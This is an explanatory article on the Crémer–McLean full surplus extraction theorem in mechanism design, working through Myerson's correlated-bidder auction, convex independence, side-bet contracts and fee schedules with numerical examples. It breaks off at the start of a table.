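# Full surplus extraction: the Crémer–McLean theorem and convex independence

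## Private information, rents and Myerson's two-bidder example

Full surplus extraction is a result in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an auction, contract or vote when the participants know things the rule-writer does not. A buyer who alone knows what a painting is worth to them can generally keep part of that value, because the seller doesn't know what price would match it. Economists call the part the buyer keeps an information rent, or simply a rent. The Crémer–McLean theorem gives conditions under which the seller can eliminate this rent, taking in as much money on average as if every buyer's value were public, while the buyers still agree to take part.

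The theorem is named after the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. Crémer and McLean (1985), *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave sufficient conditions for a seller to take the whole surplus from buyers whose valuations may depend on one another's characteristics. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they went on to characterize completely the single-object auctions in which a seller can do so. The idea appeared earlier, in a two-bidder example near the end of the economist Roger Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). A bidder's own value gives them information about the other bidder, so the seller can make them bet on the other bidder's report, with terms set so that an honest bidder breaks even on average while a liar loses money.

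### The terms

Leonid Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is a winner and a list of payments. The Crémer–McLean theorem depends on the fact that this list can include payments by the losers.

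An agent's *type*, written t, is everything the agent knows privately. In this section, a bidder's type is a single number, the most the bidder would pay for the object. Myerson distinguishes two reasons why outsiders might not know that number. If the object is a painting, they may not know how much the bidder enjoys looking at it, or the bidder may have special information about whether it is an old master. Only the first reason applies in the examples below, so a bidder who learned a rival's value would have no reason to revise their own.

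Types come from a *common prior*, a single probability distribution over all bidders' types that everyone, including the seller, knows. A bidder of type t updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and the resulting probabilities over the other bidders' types are their *belief*, π(t). Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, remarks that virtually all of game theory and information economics uses this assumption, and gives an example of what it excludes. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks 1 is twice as likely as 2, a second person thinks the reverse, and neither has any private evidence. The owner's expected value is 4/3 and the other person's is 5/3, so both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2, and both know it. Risk-neutral people with a common prior can never be in that position. The bets below exploit differences in belief, and under a common prior every such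 difference comes from something that one bidder knows and another does not.

A *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average amount of money, so a coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth 50 to them. Myerson says that the example depends heavily on risk neutrality, and that the best auction might be somewhat less extreme with risk-averse bidders.

A seller can choose among endlessly many auction games. The *revelation principle*, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, lets the seller consider only *direct mechanisms*, in which each bidder reports a type, and among these only the ones where truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each bidder does best by telling the truth as long as the others do. The proof starts with any equilibrium of any auction game, in which a bidder of type t sends the message m(t). The seller now asks for types directly and, when a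 bidder reports type t′, applies the old rules as if the bidder had sent m(t′). If a bidder of type t gained by reporting t′, the same bidder would have gained in the old game by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so the original messages would not have been an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new game, and it gives everyone the same outcomes as the old one.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no type expects to gain by reporting another type. Rules that look fair can fail this test. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) imagines a seller to whom an object is worth 0 or 80 and a buyer to whom it is worth 20 or 100. All values are equally likely, and the two are independent. A mediator hears both reports and, whenever the buyer's value is higher, proposes the price halfway between them. A seller with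 value 0 who reports truthfully sells at 10 half the time and at 50 the other half, for an average profit of 30. If the same seller claims 80, only the buyer with value 100 trades, but the price is 90 and the average profit is 45, so the seller gains by lying. Under the best plan that makes both sides honest, a trade that would benefit both still fails to happen with probability 1/12.

Agents can also decline to participate. *Interim participation* requires that each type expect a payoff of at least zero when the agent knows only their own type. *Ex post participation* is much stricter, requiring that the agent end with a payoff of at least zero whatever the others report. The sealed-bid *second-price auction*, which Vickrey (1961) proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, satisfies both. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's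 own bid decides whether they win but not the price they pay, so the best bid is their true value. Bidding less can only make them miss a worthwhile purchase, and bidding more can only make them buy at a loss. Losers pay nothing, and the object goes to whoever values it most.

### Two independent bidders

Two bidders each value the object at 10 or 100 with equal probability, independently of each other. The object is worth nothing to the seller. The total surplus, the most that the three can gain together on average, is the expected value of the higher of the two values. The higher value is 100 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, so the total surplus is 77.5.

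A second-price auction, with ties broken by a coin toss, creates all of this surplus, but the seller receives less than half of it. The price is 100 when both bidders are high and 10 otherwise, an average of 32.5. The rest goes to high types. A high type faces a low rival half the time and then pays 10 for something worth 100, so its *rent*, v(t), is 45. A type's rent is the expected gain it would keep because of its private information if the seller charged nothing further.

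Can cleverer rules recover it? In part. Suppose the seller insists on always selling to a bidder with the highest value. A low type then wins only when the rival is also low and the coin falls the right way, which has probability 1/4. Interim participation therefore caps the low type's average payment at a quarter of 10, which is 2.5. Now consider a high type who claims to be low. The lie wins an object worth 100 with probability 1/4, for an average payment of at most 2.5, so it yields at least 25 − 2.5 = 22.5. Incentive compatibility obliges the seller to leave the high type at least that much for telling the truth. Each of the two bidders is high half the time, so rents cost the seller 22.5 on average, and at most 77.5 − 22.5 = 55 remains. (Charging a high winner 70 and a low winner 10 gets exactly there. An honest high type wins three times in four and keeps 30 each time, which is again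 22.5.)

Alternatively, the seller can turn low bidders away by asking 100 and accepting nothing less. The object then sells with probability 3/4, for an expected revenue of 75. High types earn no rent, because pretending to be low no longer wins the object. The outcome is inefficient when both bidders are low, because the seller keeps an object she has no use for, although either bidder would pay 10 for it. If the seller instead sold to a pair of low bidders with some probability q, those sales would bring in 2.5q on average but raise the high types' rents by 22.5q. Revenue would be 75 − 20q, so the best q is zero.

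So the seller must give up either rent or efficiency, and with these numbers giving up efficiency earns more. The same trade-off arises in another example from Myerson's 1981 paper, where a single bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A seller who always sold would earn nothing, because the bidder would always claim a value near 0. The seller does best by setting a price of 50, which earns 25 on average and leaves the object unsold half the time.

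The seller cannot deter a high bidder from reporting low by attaching a bet on the rival's type to every low report. Because the two values are independent, low and high bidders both give the rival an even chance of being low, so any bet that averages zero for the low type also averages zero for a high type who lies. Myerson proves the broader result that, for independent values spread over an interval, the seller's average revenue depends only on who gets the object in every case and what each bidder's lowest type expects to gain.

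### Myerson's correlated bidders

Myerson then drops independence. Each bidder's value is still 10 or 100 with equal probability, but the two values are now positively correlated. Both are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A low bidder therefore believes the other bidder is low with probability 2/3, and a high bidder believes this with probability 1/3. The maximum expected surplus is 100 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 70.

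Without bets the old dilemma returns. If the seller always sells to a highest bidder and charges a low winner 10, a high type who claims to be low wins with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and is then 90 better off. The lie is worth 15, so the high type must get a rent of 15 for honesty. Rents cost the seller 15 in all, which leaves 55 (the same figure as with independent bidders, by accident). Myerson's mechanism avoids the loss with these rules:

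| Reports | Probability | Who gets the object | Payments | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | 1/3 | Either, by coin toss | The winner pays 100, the loser nothing | 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | 1/3 | The bidder who reports 100 | The winner pays 100, the low bidder pays 30 | 130 |
| Both 10 | 1/3 | Either, by coin toss | The winner receives 5, the loser receives 15 | −20 |

The average of the last column is 70, the entire surplus. Myerson concedes that this "may seem like a very strange auction". A low bidder may have to pay 30 and receive nothing, and a third of the time the seller gives away the object and pays out 20 in cash.

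The strangeness goes away once the payments come apart into two pieces. One is an ordinary sale to a highest bidder at that bidder's reported value. The other is a *side bet* that every bidder who reports 10 has to accept: pay 30 if the other bidder is high, receive 15 if the other bidder is low. (When both report 10, the winner owes 10 for the object and collects 15 on the bet, hence the 5.) Each type values the bet by its own belief:

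- For a true low type, 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 10 − 10 = 0.
- For a high type who lies, 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = 5 − 20 = −15.

The bet cancels the high type's gain of 15 from lying, leaving zero. An honest high type pays 100 for an object worth 100 and also ends with zero, so lying brings no advantage. A low type has no reason to claim to be high, since paying 100 for something worth 10 would lose 75 on average. The seller can make honesty strictly better for the high type by raising the stakes slightly. With a bet of "pay 32, receive 16", the low type still breaks even and a high type who lies loses 1 overall.

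The seller earns nothing from the bet, which honest low bidders take at fair odds. The gain comes from the high bidders, who don't take it. Because the bet makes a low report unattractive to them, the seller can charge them the full 100 and still sell to a low bidder when there is no high bidder. This assumes that the other bidder reports honestly, and Myerson points out that the same rules have an unfortunate second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim to be low.

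Interim participation holds for both types, but ex post participation fails for the low type. With probability 2/3, a low bidder gains 15, either entirely in cash or as 5 in cash and an object worth 10. With probability 1/3, the bidder pays 30 and receives nothing.

Four more terms describe the construction in a way that also applies outside auctions. The *state*, s, is whatever the payment depends on and the agent cannot control, here the rival's report. A *contract*, c(t), is a schedule of what the agent pays in each state, with a negative number where the agent receives money. A *side bet*, z(t), is the part of a contract that varies with the state, has expected value zero for the type it is meant for, and costs other types money on average. Here z(low) is −15 if the rival is low and 30 if the rival is high. Suppose the seller runs the plain auction, which leaves the high type a rent of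 15 and the low type nothing, but first makes each bidder choose one of two contracts, a flat charge of 15 or the side bet alone. A low type takes the bet because it costs nothing on average. For a high type the bet costs 15 on average, the same as the flat charge, so the high type is willing to pay the charge. Each type's expected payment under its contract then equals its rent, v(high) = 15 and v(low) = 0, and the seller's 55 from the auction becomes 70. An incentive-compatible menu of contracts with this property achieves *full extraction*.

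Myerson also shows that the seller cannot do as well without ever paying the bidders. If payments can only go from bidder to seller, the best average revenue falls to 66 2/3. The seller earns this by keeping the object when both bidders report 10 and otherwise selling it to a high bidder for 100. Myerson finds this by linear programming, which applies because, with finitely many values, the seller's revenue and all the constraints are linear in the payments and the winning probabilities.

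A small calculation shows why the ban hurts. Suppose the seller still sells when both bidders are low. Let a be what a low bidder pays on average when the rival is low, and b what they pay when the rival is high. A low bidder wins with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is worth 10/3 to them, so interim participation requires 2a/3 + b/3 to be at most 10/3. That allows b to go as high as 10 − 2a. With b at this ceiling, a high type who claims to be low gains

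1/3 × (50 − a) − 2/3 × (10 − 2a) = 10 + a.

The temptation falls to zero only if a = −10, meaning that low bidders receive 10 each on average when both are low, as they do in Myerson's table. If a cannot go below zero, the bet can only take money from a low bidder, so it must stay small or the honest low type will refuse it. The high type then keeps a rent of at least 10, and rents cost the seller at least 10 on average. Selling to low pairs adds only 3 1/3 to the surplus, so the seller earns more by shutting low bidders out and again has to choose between rent and efficiency.

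Myerson expected side bets of this sort to arise commonly whenever values are not independent, but gave no general condition for them. With two types whose beliefs differ, some bet is always fair to one and unfavorable to the other, though the stakes have to be very large when the beliefs are close together. With more types, each bet has to be fair to the type it is meant for and unfavorable to all the others. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) restates Crémer and McLean's condition for every type to have such a bet when there are finitely many types and states. The condition depends only on the probabilities that each type assigns to the states, not on the size of the rents.

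## The convex independence condition and the contracts that take the whole rent

With two types, a seller can extract the whole rent whenever the types' beliefs differ. Adding a third type can prevent this even when all three beliefs are different, for a reason that isn't specific to auctions. McAfee and Reny's *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (1992) studies the problem in *reduced form*. An initial game, such as an auction, a negotiation or a purchase from a shop, leaves each type t with a rent v(t), and no other detail of the game matters. The designer then charges the agent for taking part, and the charge can depend on a state s that the agent does not control. An agent who dislikes every charge on offer stays out and gets zero.

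Pastrian (2025), in *Full Surplus Extraction and Consideration Sets*, uses the second-price auction as an example of such a game. A winning bidder gains the difference between their own value and the highest rival bid, and the bidder's rent is the average gain under their belief. Among Myerson's correlated bidders, a high type has a 1/3 chance of buying something worth 100 for 10, so its rent is 30, twice the 15 that the plain auction left it. The seller therefore doubles the two charges offered beforehand, to a flat 30 or a bet in which the bidder pays 60 if the rival is high and receives 30 if the rival is low. The auction brings in 40 on average and the entry charges another 30, for a total of 70, which is again the whole surplus.

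These charges depend only on the rival's bid, which a bidder cannot influence, so a bidder's best bid is still their true value whichever charge they have chosen. The designer can therefore treat v(t) as a fixed number.

Now suppose there are finitely many types and finitely many states. A belief π(t) and a contract c are then both lists with one entry for each state. The expression π(t)·c stands for the payment that type t expects under the contract: multiply the payment in each state by its probability and add up the results. Full extraction requires a menu with a contract c(t) for each type such that

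- π(t)·c(t) = v(t) for every type t, and
- π(s)·c(t) ≥ v(s) for every type t and every other type s.

Under the equality, each type's expected payment equals its whole rent, so it is just willing to take part. The inequality expresses incentive compatibility. Type s has the same rent whichever contract it picks, so it picks the one with the lowest expected payment. It expects to pay v(s) under its own contract, so it has no reason to switch as long as every other contract has an expected payment of at least v(s).

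The Crémer–McLean theorem for finitely many types and states is that the designer can find, for every possible profile of rents, a menu of contracts that takes the whole rent if and only if no type's belief is a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. This condition is called *convex independence*. Crémer and McLean wrote in the abstract of their 1988 paper that their result hinges on constructing "lotteries with the correct properties", and the proof consists of building those lotteries.

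### Building the contracts

Convex independence means that each type t has a belief π(t) outside the *convex hull* of the other types' beliefs, which is the set of all weighted averages of those beliefs. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees a flat surface with π(t) strictly on one side and the whole hull on the other. There is therefore a list of payments w, one for each state, such that type t expects to pay strictly less than any other type does.

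The list w may not be fair to type t, but that is easy to fix. Subtract the constant π(t)·w from the payment in every state. Probabilities add up to one, so this lowers everybody's expected payment by the same amount and leaves the differences between types alone. The result is a side bet z(t) with

π(t)·z(t) = 0 and π(s)·z(t) > 0 for every other type s.

Next, scale the bet by a number α(t) and add a flat charge equal to the rent:

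c(t) = v(t) + α(t)z(t).

Type t expects to pay v(t) whatever the scale, since the bet averages zero for it. Another type s expects to pay v(t) + α(t) × π(s)·z(t), and this has to be at least v(s). So the scale must satisfy

α(t) ≥ (v(s) − v(t)) / (π(s)·z(t)) for every other type s.

All the denominators are positive, and because there are finitely many types, one of these ratios is the largest. Any scale at or above it works. Repeating the steps for each type completes the menu. Pastrian sets α(t) equal to the largest ratio, which leaves at least one other type indifferent between its own contract and c(t). *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* sets α(t) strictly higher, so that every type strictly prefers its own contract.

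In each ratio, the numerator is the extra rent that type s would like to protect, and the denominator is what s loses on one unit of the bet. That loss is tiny when the two beliefs nearly coincide, so close beliefs call for large stakes. For the type with the highest rent, every numerator is zero or negative, so its contract can be a flat charge with no bet. The proof does not use the fact that v(t) is a rent, so the same steps produce a menu whose expected payments equal any other numbers the designer chooses, provided the agents still want to take part.

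The geometry is easiest to picture with three states. Each belief is then a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state. A bet corresponds to a straight line across the triangle. People whose beliefs lie on the line think the bet is fair, those on one side expect to lose, and those on the other expect to win. Convex independence means that each type's belief is a separate corner of the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around all the types' beliefs. Through any corner, you can draw a line that touches the polygon only at that point. This line gives a side bet that the type at that corner considers fair and every other type expects to lose.

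A belief inside the polygon has no such line. As Pastrian explains, any line through it leaves types on both sides, so a bet with an expected loss for some of them has an expected gain for others. A belief partway along an edge has no such line either. The only line through it with no types on the winning side runs along the edge, and the types at both ends would also consider that bet fair.

The number of states limits how many types can pass the test, though less than one might expect. With two states the beliefs are points on a line segment, only the two outermost are corners, and a third type always lies between two others. With three states there is no limit, because a hundred beliefs spaced around a circle are all corners of one polygon. (Full rank, the stronger condition that beliefs be linearly independent, allows no more types than there are states.)

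### Three types and three states

Suppose there are three equally likely types, A, B and C, and three states. Type A assigns the states probabilities (.6, .2, .2), type B (.2, .6, .2) and type C (.2, .2, .6), so each considers a different state the most likely. The rents of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 10.

Type A's bet is (−2, 3, 3), so the buyer receives 2 in the first state and pays 3 in either of the others. Type A expects to pay −1.2 + .6 + .6 = 0, while types B and C each expect to pay −.4 + 1.8 + .6 = 2. The ratios are (2 − 0)/2 = 1 for B and (10 − 0)/2 = 5 for C, so the scale has to be at least 5. A's rent is zero, so nothing is added to the scaled bet, and a scale of 5 gives A the contract (−10, 15, 15).

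For type B the matching bet is (3, −2, 3), which is fair to B and costs A and C 2 each on average. The ratio for A is negative and the ratio for C is (10 − 2)/2 = 4. The contract is a flat 2 plus four times the bet, which gives (14, −6, 14). Type C has the highest rent and simply pays 10. Each type's expected payment under each contract is as follows:

| Contract | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
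| A's contract (−10, 15, 15) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B's contract (14, −6, 14) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| C's contract, a flat 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rent from the prior game | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Every type pays exactly its rent under its own contract and would pay at least its rent under any other. The designer collects 4 on average. If her charges could not depend on the state, she would have to offer every type the same charge. The best such charge is 10, which only C would accept, so she would earn 3 1/3 on average.

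Type C is indifferent among all three contracts. The designer can make C's choice strict by raising the two scales by one unit each, which changes A's contract to (−12, 18, 18) and B's to (17, −8, 17). On average, C would then pay 12 under either of them and so prefers the flat 10, while A and B still pay 0 and 2.

### When one belief is a mixture of others

The proof in the other direction is short. Suppose type t's belief is a weighted average of other types' beliefs, with weights λ(s) that add up to one, and suppose some menu nevertheless extracts everything. Each of those other types satisfies π(s)·c(t) ≥ v(s). Multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. On the left, the average of the expected payments is the same as the expected payment under the averaged belief. That belief is π(t), so the left side is π(t)·c(t), or v(t). Therefore

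v(t) ≥ the weighted average of the other types' rents v(s).

When type t's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, the prior game can give t a rent below the same weighted average of their rents. In that case no menu can extract everything. Any contract that t would accept has an expected cost to at least one of those other types that is less than its own rent, so that type keeps a gain.

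*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* proves the same point by giving type t a smaller rent than every other type. If a menu extracts all of these rents, subtracting v(t) from c(t) leaves a bet that is fair to t, and every other type s expects to lose at least v(s) − v(t) > 0 on it. So if a designer can extract every profile of rents, the bets from the first half of the proof must exist.

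With two states and three types, full extraction can succeed or fail. If the low, middle and high types assign probabilities of .2, .5 and .8 to the first state, the middle belief is the average of the other two, so convex independence fails. Full extraction then requires the middle type's rent to be at least the average of the other two types' rents.

With rents of 0, 2 and 10, the average of the low and high types' rents is 5, but the middle type's rent is only 2, so the designer cannot extract the full rent from all three. If she charges the middle type a flat 2, the high type takes the same contract and keeps 8. She could add a bet that breaks even for the middle type and is just large enough to raise the high type's expected payment to 10. But the low type's beliefs lie equally far from the middle type's in the opposite direction, so the low type would expect to receive 6 and would take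 the contract.

With rents of 0, 8 and 10 she succeeds. The average is still 5, but now the middle rent is above it. These contracts work:

- The low type pays 24 in the first state and receives 6 in the second. This averages 0 for the low type, 9 for the middle type and 18 for the high type.
- The middle type pays 13 in the first state and 3 in the second. This averages 5 for the low type, 8 for the middle type and 11 for the high type.
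- The high type pays a flat 10.

The middle type's contract still contains a bet that favors the low type, which would pay 5 under it instead of 8 under a flat charge. But 5 is far more than the low type's rent of zero, so the bet does not attract it. The beliefs are the same in both cases and only the rents have changed. Without convex independence, whether full extraction is possible depends on the particular rents, so the theorem has to cover every profile of rents.

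In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2016) study a single bidder and an outside signal, such as how often people click on an advertisement for an unusual search term. A seller who extracts everything must always sell the object, so the rent at stake is the bidder's entire value. They prove that full extraction is possible if and only if some convex function of the belief about the signal equals minus the value at each type's belief. Equivalently, the rents must lie on a concave curve as a function of the belief, one that never bends upward.

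The expected payment under any one contract is linear in the belief. Each type picks the cheapest contract, so at each belief the payment is the lowest of several straight lines, and this always gives a concave curve. Rents of 0, 8 and 10 fit such a curve because they climb by 8 and then by 2, but rents of 0, 2 and 10 don't, because they climb by 2 and then by 8. Under convex independence, no belief lies between others, so any rents fit some concave curve.

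When extraction fails, the designer again faces a tradeoff between rent and efficiency. Take rents of 0, 2 and 10 again, with the three types equally likely. If all three take part, the middle type pays at most 2, and by the averaging argument the outer two together pay at most 4. The designer then collects at most 6 from the three types, an average of 2 instead of 4. She does better by excluding the middle type and charging the low type 0 and the high type 10 in expectation, which earns an average of 3 1/3 across the three types.

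Economists have long known how to pay people for reporting their beliefs honestly, usually with a *scoring rule*, a payment that depends on the probability someone reports and on what then happens. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firm that predicts the result of a drug trial, where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the firm reports μ and receives 1 − (μ − x)², it does best by reporting the probability it believes. This works for beliefs of .2, .5 and .8 alike, even though .5 is a mixture of the other two, so it may seem odd that a mixed belief can prevent full surplus extraction.

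Full extraction requires control over expected payments as well as honest reports, and Azrieli and colleagues point out that such rules give very little of that control. If the rule becomes a charge of (μ − x)², an honest type that gives the first state probability p expects to pay p(1 − p), which is .16, .25 and .16 for the low, middle and high types. Scaling the charge, or adding payments that depend only on the state, changes these figures but keeps them on a concave curve, so they cannot match rents of 0, 2 and 10. McAfee and Reny pointed out in 1992 that extraction requires the designer to match any function of the type with the expected payments of some incentive-compatible scheme, a much stronger condition than strict honesty. In *Elicitability* the person reporting can hold any mixture of beliefs, so convex independence fails and full extraction is not possible, although a great deal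 of honest reporting is.

### One belief for each type

Two types with identical beliefs also violate convex independence, since each belief is trivially a mixture of the other. Every contract has the same expected cost for both. Suppose a fourth type, D, has A's belief of (.6, .2, .2) and a rent of 3. Type D can take A's contract at no expected cost and keep the 3. The designer could raise the expected cost of that contract to 3, but A would then refuse to take part.

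Economists say that *beliefs determine preferences* when any two types with the same belief also have the same value. Independent bidders violate this condition in the most extreme way, because all of a bidder's types share one belief. Types that share both a belief and a rent don't by themselves prevent full extraction, since the same contract can take the whole rent from both.

The theorem also requires each type to have only one belief, and the designer to know it. A side bet is fair only for beliefs on a line, so it stops being fair if the type's real belief is slightly off that line. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) considers types whose beliefs could lie anywhere in a region. If the region is rich enough, the only contract that costs type t exactly v(t) under every belief in it is a flat charge of v(t). Any type with a higher rent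 will take that contract and keep the difference.

### A public signal instead of a rival's report

The proof works for any state, not only another bidder's report, if types differ in their beliefs about it, the agent cannot influence it, and both sides can see it when payment is due. Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, consider a buyer who does not know a seller's costs but will later see a public signal correlated with them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the seller's private information to make no difference to the buyer. *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design* describes the lottery they use, which rewards each type for one value of the signal and punishes it equally for all the others. A's contract of (−10, 15, 15) has this shape.

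A bet on an outside signal stays fair even if other bidders lie, unlike the bets in Myerson's auction, which depend on rivals' reports. The designer can also offer such a bet to a single agent with no rivals.

Contracts that extract the full surplus can lose credibility when only the designer sees the signal. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) studies a seller who has a machine-learning prediction of each buyer's value. The prediction is sometimes the true value plus noise, and sometimes a plausible number unrelated to the buyer. The buyers' values are independent, so all the correlation comes from the predictions. The seller can still extract the whole surplus, but only through "highly non-credible designs", because a seller who alone sees the signal can always announce one that makes the buyer owe money.

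Lobel and colleagues therefore require the seller to publish the predictions along with the rules. A buyer who already knows the state has nothing left to bet on, so buyers earn rents again. With one buyer and predictions that are either exact or unrelated to the buyer's value, the seller does best by posting a price. She ignores low predictions, sets the price equal to intermediate ones, caps the price when the prediction is high, and follows the prediction again when it is very high.

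### Agents who consider only some contracts

The theorem assumes that every type compares every contract on the menu. Pastrian drops this assumption and gives each type a *consideration set*, the types it could pretend to be. Certificates or reputation might limit what an agent can credibly claim, and some people do not look at all the options.

The imitators of type t are the types that would consider taking t's contract. The proof is the same as before, except that the side bet z(t) has to be unfavorable only to the imitators, and only their ratios enter the bound on α(t). So the designer can extract every profile of rents if each type's belief lies outside the convex hull of its imitators' beliefs. If some type's belief lies inside that hull, the averaging argument produces rents that no truthful menu can fully extract. When every type considers every contract, the imitators of t are all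 the other types, and the condition is convex independence again.

The types with beliefs .2, .5 and .8 and rents 0, 2 and 10 show that extracting type t's whole rent depends on which other types consider t's contract, not on which contracts t considers. Suppose the high type considers only its own contract. Then only the low type might imitate the middle type, and a flat charge of 2 in the middle type's contract is enough to deter it. The designer can charge the high type a flat 10, give the low type the same bet as before, and extract everything. Now suppose instead that the middle type considers only its own contract. This doesn't help the designer, because the low and high types still consider the middle type's contract, and their beliefs lie on either side of the middle type's.

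Pastrian applies the result to a buyer who hires a firm for a project that may finish late. Each firm privately knows its own risk of delay, and the contract can depend only on whether the project is on time. With two states, convex independence allows at most two types of firm. But suppose a firm cannot claim a lower risk than it has, because it would need a certificate, and will not claim a risk more than two steps above its own, because that would hurt its reputation. Every imitator of a given firm then has a lower risk than that firm. No firm's belief lies between those of its imitators, so the buyer can pay each firm exactly its expected cost, however many types there are. If firms could also understate their risk, a firm could have imitators with both higher and lower risks, and the result would fail.

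Two types with the same belief and different rents can also coexist in this model, as long as neither considers the other's contract. Pastrian suggests that such contracts might work in health insurance, because many policyholders keep their current policy without comparing it with others.

One limitation of the result is that it covers only menus in which each type takes the contract with its own label. In an example of Pastrian's, type 4's belief is a mixture of the beliefs of types 1, 2 and 3, which all consider contract 4, so for some rents no truthful menu extracts everything. Types 3 and 4 consider only contracts 3 and 4, and no other type considers contract 3. The designer can still extract everything by writing contract 4 for type 3 and contract 3 for type 4, because type 3's belief is not a mixture of the other types' beliefs and only type 3 could be tempted by the contract meant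 for type 4.

The more serious one is that the consideration sets stay fixed whatever the designer offers. Pastrian acknowledges that in a more general model they would depend on the mechanism. That would matter for insurance, because people who never compare policies while their own is a fairly good deal may well start once it takes everything they gain from being insured.

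## Full extraction in auctions with finitely many values

In an auction, the state that a bidder's payment depends on is the list of the other bidders' reports, so the seller needs every bidder to be honest at the same time. Crémer and McLean's 1988 paper deals with two standards of honesty. In a *Bayesian* equilibrium, the kind in Myerson's example, honesty is best on average as long as the others are honest too. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* if it is best whatever the others report, as in a second-price auction. Both standards allow full extraction, but under different conditions. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, summarize them as a "cone condition" for Bayesian equilibrium and the stronger full-rank condition for dominant strategies. (The cone condition rules out any type whose belief is a sum of the others' beliefs with nonnegative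 weights. Beliefs add up to one, so the weights must too, and the condition is the same as convex independence.)

The 1988 paper assumes that bidders know their own values. The 1985 paper does not, and uses a standard of honesty between these two.

### One fee for every type

For Myerson's two correlated bidders, the charge for entering the second-price auction was either a flat 30 or a bet in which the bidder pays 60 if the rival's value is high and receives 30 if it is low. A high type also expects to pay 30 under the bet, since 2/3 × 60 − 1/3 × 30 = 30. The seller can therefore drop the flat charge and make both bidders take the bet, and truthful bidding remains dominant.

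Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, describe the general version in the same way. The seller runs a second-price auction and then charges or pays each bidder an amount that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Let f be the list of fees, one for each state, and let h be the list of rents from the second-price auction, one for each type. Let Γ be the table of beliefs, with a row for each type and a column for each state. Type t's expected fee is its row of Γ multiplied by f, so the seller extracts everything if

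Γf = h.

This system has one equation per type and one unknown per state. If one row of Γ is a linear combination of other rows, that type's expected fee is the same combination of the other types' expected fees for every f, so the system has no solution unless the rents in h satisfy the same relation. If the rows are linearly independent, a solution exists for every h. A single fee schedule can therefore extract any list of rents exactly when Γ has full row rank, which is why Fu and colleagues use "Crémer–McLean condition" for linear independence instead of convex independence.

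When two bidders have the same number of possible values, Γ is square, and an arbitrary square matrix usually has full rank. If the values are independent, however, all rows of Γ are identical, so its rank is one. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Papadimitriou, 2010) therefore calls the uncorrelated case a "singularity".

### Five values

Nishimura (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*, works out the fees for two bidders whose values can be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each of the five pairs of equal values has probability 8/100, and each of the twenty pairs of unequal values has probability 3/100. A bidder therefore believes that the rival has the same value with probability .4 and each of the other four values with probability .15.

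In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 20 gains 20 against a rival with value 0 and 10 against a rival with value 10, so the rent is .15 × (20 + 10) = 4.5. The other rents follow in the same way.

| Value | Rent of a bidder with this value | Fee a bidder pays when the rival bids this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −18 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −12 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 30 | 9 | 18 |
| 40 | 15 | 42 |

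A bidder assigns probability .15 to each fee, plus an extra .25 to the fee at their own value. The expected fee is therefore .15 times the sum of all five fees, plus .25 times the fee at the bidder's own value. Each of the five equations sets this expected fee equal to the bidder's rent, and adding them up shows that the fees sum to the same total as the rents, which is 30. Each rent therefore equals .15 × 30 = 4.5 plus a quarter of the fee beside it in the table, so the fee is 4 × (rent − 4.5).

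A bidder with value 0 expects to pay .4 × (−18) + .15 × (−12 + 0 + 18 + 42) = −7.2 + 7.2 = 0. A bidder with value 40 expects to pay .4 × 42 + .15 × (−18 − 12 + 0 + 18) = 16.8 − 1.8 = 15. In both cases the expected payment equals the bidder's rent.

The higher of the two values is 40, 30, 20, 10 or 0 with probabilities .32, .26, .20, .14 and .08, so the expected full surplus is 12.8 + 7.8 + 4 + 1.4 = 26. The second-price auction raises 14 of this on average, which leaves each bidder an average rent of 6. The fees collect an average of 6 from each bidder, so the seller's expected revenue is 26.

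Bidders receive money when the rival bids low and pay when the rival bids high. A bidder with value 0 whose rival has value 40 pays 42 and gets nothing, so the participation constraint holds at the interim stage but not ex post. Truthful bidding is dominant once a bidder has entered, but whether entering is worthwhile depends on how the rival bids, because the expected fee equals the rent only if the rival bids truthfully. If the rival always bids 40, the fee is always 42.

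### Where one fee fails and a menu works

Convex independence can hold without full rank. Suppose a bidder's value is 0, 10, 20 or 30, and the only rival's value is 0, 10 or 20. The bidder's beliefs about the rival, and the rents from a second-price auction, are as follows:

| Bidder's value | Probability that the rival's value is 0, 10, 20 | Rent |
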